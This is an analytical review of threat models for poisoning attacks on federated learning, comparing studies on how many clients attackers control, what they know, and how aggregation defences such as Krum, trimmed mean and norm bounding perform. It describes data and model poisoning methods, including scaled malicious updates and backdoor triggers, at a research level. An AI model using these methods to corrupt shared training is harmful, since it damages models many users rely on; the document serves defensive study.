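Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, made the most detailed case for this objection in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They classify attackers by whether they write updates or only alter data, whether they can read the global model, and whether they attack once before training or repeatedly during it. They consider only two of the eight combinations practical, the data poisoner and the model poisoner mentioned earlier. The data poisoner never sees the model and attacks once, before training, while the model poisoner reads the model and writes a new malicious update whenever the server picks one of its clients.

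They reject the other six for three reasons. A model poisoner has to break into a phone to write its updates, and can then also read the model. An attacker with that access would not settle for altering data or attacking only once. A data poisoner that can't see the model has nothing to adapt to during training.

Using the app does not help this "nobox" attacker, because the model that makes predictions on a phone is not the one in training.

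Shejwalkar and colleagues also set aside any attacker with access to all clients' data, which they call impractical in a real deployment. The two attackers they keep know only their own clients' data, but they are still allowed to know about the defence. Both know the aggregation rule, and the model poisoner also knows the threshold for norm bounding.

The paper estimates that a data poisoner could control up to 0.1% of the clients in a large deployment, and a model poisoner up to 0.01%. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices. For an app with a billion users, such as Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, while the 25% that some published attacks assume is 250 million. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, 100,000 phones would cost about $2.5 million.

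The attacker would also have to avoid anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could instead steal passwords or run ransomware. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary criminals would bother, but it applies less to a competitor or a government that wants to damage the model itself.

### Results with few malicious clients

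Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated training on phones with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 or 50 per round. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy under plain averaging, taken from the paper's introduction.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
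| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper's detailed results are inconsistent with the first row. In them, FEMNIST accuracy is 82.3% without an attack and falls by about 5 points under data poisoning and 2 under model poisoning. So it is unclear which attack did more harm on that dataset.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, because the server rarely picks a malicious client. This conclusion depends on short training runs with few clients per round. In their FEMNIST experiment, with 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, the server would pick a model poisoner's client only about 2.5 times. But under plain averaging the attacker can multiply its update by as much as 10²⁰, and they acknowledge that a single such update stops the model from learning any further. Since they score each run by its best round, their figures for model poisoning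 probably show how good the model was before the first malicious update.

Google's keyboard model was trained with about 500 phones per round. At that scale, if 0.01% of phones were malicious, the server would pick one about once every 20 rounds, and plain averaging would fail almost immediately. An operator could automatically reject absurdly large updates, but that would already be a simple defence.

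The paper makes a much stronger case for simple defences. With 1% of clients compromised, 100 times the practical share for model poisoning, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding.

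Limiting how much data each client may use was often enough to defend against data poisoning. The attack works better when malicious clients train on a lot of mislabelled data, and some experiments gave each of them 20,000 FEMNIST images, compared with about 20 for an honest client.

These results all concern the number of malicious clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test an attacker that sees the honest updates, so they did not measure how much seeing them would help when few clients are malicious. Under norm bounding, it probably could not help much in any one round, because the threshold limits how far each malicious update can move the average, whatever the attacker knows.

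One of their experiments does concern the attacker's knowledge of the model, though not of the honest updates. In one version of data poisoning, the attacker trains a surrogate model and gives each example the label that the surrogate considers least likely. The attack did less harm when the surrogate's architecture differed from the global model's, as it might if the attacker had to guess the architecture.

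### TFLlib

Chen and colleagues built a testing framework called TFLlib to find out how poisoning attacks perform under more realistic conditions. They object both to attackers that see honest updates and to attackers that control too many clients or take part in every round. In TFLlib:

- malicious clients can use one another's updates, including past ones, but not honest clients' updates
- the server picks clients at random, 10 out of 100 per round, so a malicious client has no guaranteed place
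- between 1% and 10% of clients are malicious
- attackers do not enlarge their updates to outweigh everyone else's
- the server uses plain averaging and no defence against poisoning, as most of the platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed do

The framework covers images, text and tables of records, with two datasets of each. Its "practical" setting simulates clients with different mixes of data, weaker devices that do less training, and poor connections that lose some updates. The "ideal" setting removes these differences, except that FEMNIST keeps its natural division by writer.

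Chen and colleagues also measure success differently. Papers on backdoors usually report the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants) in the final round. TFLlib reports the average and standard deviation of this rate over the last tenth of training. If the rates in the last five rounds were 95%, 20%, 90%, 15% and 95%, the final-round figure would be 95%, but the average would be 63%, with a standard deviation of 37 points. For untargeted attacks, TFLlib measures the loss of accuracy over the same period.

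Chen and colleagues published results only for backdoors, using charts and descriptions without a table of figures. Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets in the ideal setting, but success varied much more between attacks and datasets in the practical setting. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack that targets unusual inputs remained effective, while three others had much lower success rates whatever the share of malicious clients.

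On the Purchase dataset, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed there, which an operator would notice. More malicious clients did not always make an attack more successful. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR10 and both text datasets, so Chen and colleagues consider backdoors a real but less uniform threat.

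The paper attributes the difference partly to random selection and to the small number of attackers. However, it defines the two settings only by the clients' data, devices and connections, and its charts use the same range of shares of malicious clients for both. The comparison therefore mainly shows the effect of differences between clients. It does not measure how much an attacker loses by controlling fewer clients or by not seeing honest updates.

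The ban on enlarged updates could also explain some of the failures, because model replacement, which was largely ineffective on Purchase, normally relies on enlarging the malicious update.

TFLlib includes untargeted attacks such as Min-Max, LIE and the Fang attack, but Chen and colleagues left those results out because they were incomplete. So far, they have argued for more realistic tests of untargeted poisoning but have not published measurements of how the attacks perform in such tests.

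### Disagreement about what is practical

In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) also tested only attackers they considered realistic. The researchers trained models to detect spam text messages and Android malware. The table compares the assumptions in the three papers.

| Paper | Practical share for data poisoning | Practical share for model poisoning | Attacker sees honest updates |
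|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.01% | No |
| Bi and colleagues | Up to 5% | Up to 1% | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 1% to 10% | 1% to 10% | No |

All three papers rule out access to the honest updates, but their limits on model poisoning differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Bi and colleagues set limits 50 and 100 times as high as those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, yet describe them as consistent with those limits.

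Within its limits, data poisoning lowered the accuracy of Bi and colleagues' models by at most 0.14 percentage points. Model poisoning by 1% of clients lowered it by at most 1.52 points when the updates were combined by plain averaging, and using the trimmed mean instead reduced that loss to 0.09 points.

The 1.52-point figure probably understates the danger of plain averaging. Bi and colleagues used LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum, which are designed to get past robust rules, but an attacker facing plain averaging could simply send an enormous update. Their results with higher shares of malicious clients also suggest that these attacks were a poor choice. With 40% of clients malicious, data poisoning lowered the spam detector's accuracy by 98.6 points and model poisoning by only about 2, even though a model poisoner could have sent the same updates as the data poisoner.

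Other researchers have accepted the objection that attackers are assumed to know too much, and have designed attacks that need less knowledge. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which attacks models that keep adapting to their users after deployment, includes a lack of access to other clients' data or updates among its criteria for realism. The attackers in *XFED*, who act alone, also lack this access, and the paper reports that they got past eight defences. They still controlled a substantial share of the clients, so this result does not answer the objection about the number of attackers.

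The evidence suggests that the number of malicious clients matters more than access to the honest updates. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments with 20% of clients malicious, removing that access typically reduced the damage by only 1.5 points. With 1% of clients malicious, most attacks on robust rules did less than one point of damage in total. The two results come from different experiments with different attacks, so the comparison is rough.

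An attacker with as many phones as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical might still have plenty of information. If it controlled 100,000 of a billion phones and the server picked 500 phones each round, it would see the model in about 5% of rounds. In those rounds it could train the model on data from as many of its phones as it liked, and so estimate the honest updates far better than the attackers in most experiments. But it would usually control only one of the 500 updates, and could do harm only through that one.

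### The cost of over-preparing

Defences can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients, non-IID data and no attacker.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6 |
| Norm bounding | 86.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 |
| DnC | 86.1 |
| Median | 84.2 |
| Bulyan | 81.1 |
| Krum | 46.9 |

An operator who chose Krum would lose 39.7 points of accuracy in every training run to guard against an attack that might never come. Most of the other rules reduce accuracy little or not at all, so this is an argument against Krum and, to a lesser extent, Bulyan. Krum also often did badly in tests with a strong attacker, so its loss of accuracy is not an argument against such tests.

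Some rules are also slow. Krum and Multi-Krum compare every pair of updates across all the model's parameters, which takes about 12.5 million comparisons for a round with 5,000 clients. Norm bounding only computes the length of each update. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the slower rules unsuitable for deployments of that size.

Against a weak attacker, a robust rule may even do worse than plain averaging. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers that can only change the labels on their data. It proves that if clients' data differ enough, the error of the plain average is "order-optimal", meaning no other rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In its experiments, leading robust rules did not always do better than the average. A robust rule may discard honest clients with unusual data, and an attacker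 who can only change labels may do too little harm to justify that loss.

On the other side, *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods designed for arbitrary misbehaviour are also optimal, up to constant factors, against data poisoning. Preparing for the stronger attacker therefore need not weaken the guarantee against the weaker one. The two results are compatible because more than one method can achieve the best possible order of error, and because an attacker that can corrupt whole datasets is stronger than one that can change only labels. Neither result shows which method will be more accurate on a given task, since constant factors can change accuracy by many percentage points.

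### Weighing attackers by their probability

Suppose defence X loses 5 points of accuracy to a white-box attacker, which sees every honest update, and 4 to a black-box attacker, which has to estimate them. Defence Y loses 20 points to the white-box attacker and 1 to the black-box attacker. If an attack is certain and the attacker is white-box with probability p, the expected losses are

X: 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p

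Y: 20p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 19p

X has the lower expected loss only if 4 + p is less than 1 + 19p, or p is greater than 1/6. If p is 5%, the expected loss is 4.05 points with X and 1.95 with Y. An operator who looked only at the white-box results would choose X and lose about twice as much on average as with Y.

The threshold is higher if X also reduces accuracy when nobody attacks. If X lowers accuracy by one extra point in every training run and half of all runs are attacked, p has to exceed 5/18, or about 28%.

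The threshold can be much lower with real defences. In Yan and colleagues' tests on FEMNIST, DnC lost 75.1 points to the full-knowledge attacker and 11.7 to the partial-knowledge one, while FLTrust lost at most 13.9 to either. With those figures, FLTrust has the lower expected loss if the probability of a full-knowledge attacker is above about 3.5%, so an operator who thinks such an attacker very unlikely could still have good reason to choose it.

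Expected loss also treats a 20-point fall as four times as bad as a 5-point fall. For a model that helps doctors diagnose patients, the larger fall could be far worse than that, which would favour X even at lower values of p.

### Attackers that could exceed the limits

An attacker could cheaply gain a large share of all clients by adding fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues estimate the cost of attacking a model trained on connected devices such as traffic cameras. They assume that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application and has real data. The table shows the results on CIFAR10 under the median rule when 20% of all clients are malicious.

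| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8 |
| 5 compromised and 244 fake, with synthetic data | $500 | 11.5 |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6 |

The damage is measured, but the prices are assumed and the project has only about 1,000 honest clients. To make up 20% of the clients of an app with a billion real users, an attacker would need 250 million fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that apps such as Gboard and Siri can keep out fake clients on that scale, but think that applications built on third-party software may not be able to. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. This is sensible advice, but a provider that has not followed it still faces the attack. Using fake clients also addresses only the objection about numbers, because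 it doesn't let the attacker see the honest updates.

An insider could control many clients and also have the knowledge that the strong attacker is assumed to have. Shejwalkar and colleagues think it more plausible that someone inside the company behind an app would control a double-digit percentage of its clients than that a botnet would. They add that an insider could probably control the server too, which would put the attack outside the usual threat model. That seems right for an insider with full control, but an employee might be able to read the updates without being able to change the model. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates from such an employee, and none of these papers offers evidence of how often employees have this kind of access.

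The limits on the number of malicious clients hardly apply in a small consortium, where one dishonest member out of 20 is 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss model poisoning in this setting because the members are bound by contract and run professionally maintained systems, so an outsider would have to break into a member organisation, such as a bank, and stay there unnoticed. They tested only data poisoning, in which some of the organisations' customers supply bad data, and found no effect even under plain averaging.

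This argument works better against outsiders than against members. Shejwalkar and colleagues give competing banks as an example of clients that don't trust one another, and cite sabotage by a competitor as a reason to worry about untargeted attacks. A contract makes sabotage risky, but much less so if nobody can detect the sabotage.

Some experiments have tested attacks on small groups. With 20 clients, Bi and colleagues found that one client with entirely mislabelled data lowered the spam detector's accuracy by only 0.06 points, while four lowered it by 6.6 points on average, with large differences between runs. In Wang and Zuccon's model poisoning experiments, which had only ten clients, three or four malicious ones did serious damage without seeing any honest updates. These results don't measure how likely members are to attack.

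The objection that an attacker would not know the other participants' updates fails where participants train without a server, because they send their updates directly to one another and each sees some or all of the others'. This follows from how such systems work, but it does not show how common they are. Shejwalkar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both study training with a server.

The last reply is that nobody knows how likely a strong attacker is. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not estimate the probability, and the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that it is low, since by their own account small untargeted attacks can go unnoticed for a long time.

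The probability p also depends on which defence the operator chooses. In the example above, intercepting the honest updates lets an attacker do 19 more points of damage against Y but only one more against X. If the operator picks Y because white-box attackers are rare, attackers have more reason to intercept updates. The operator therefore needs to estimate p separately for each defence, and past attacks on X would be a poor guide to attacks on Y.
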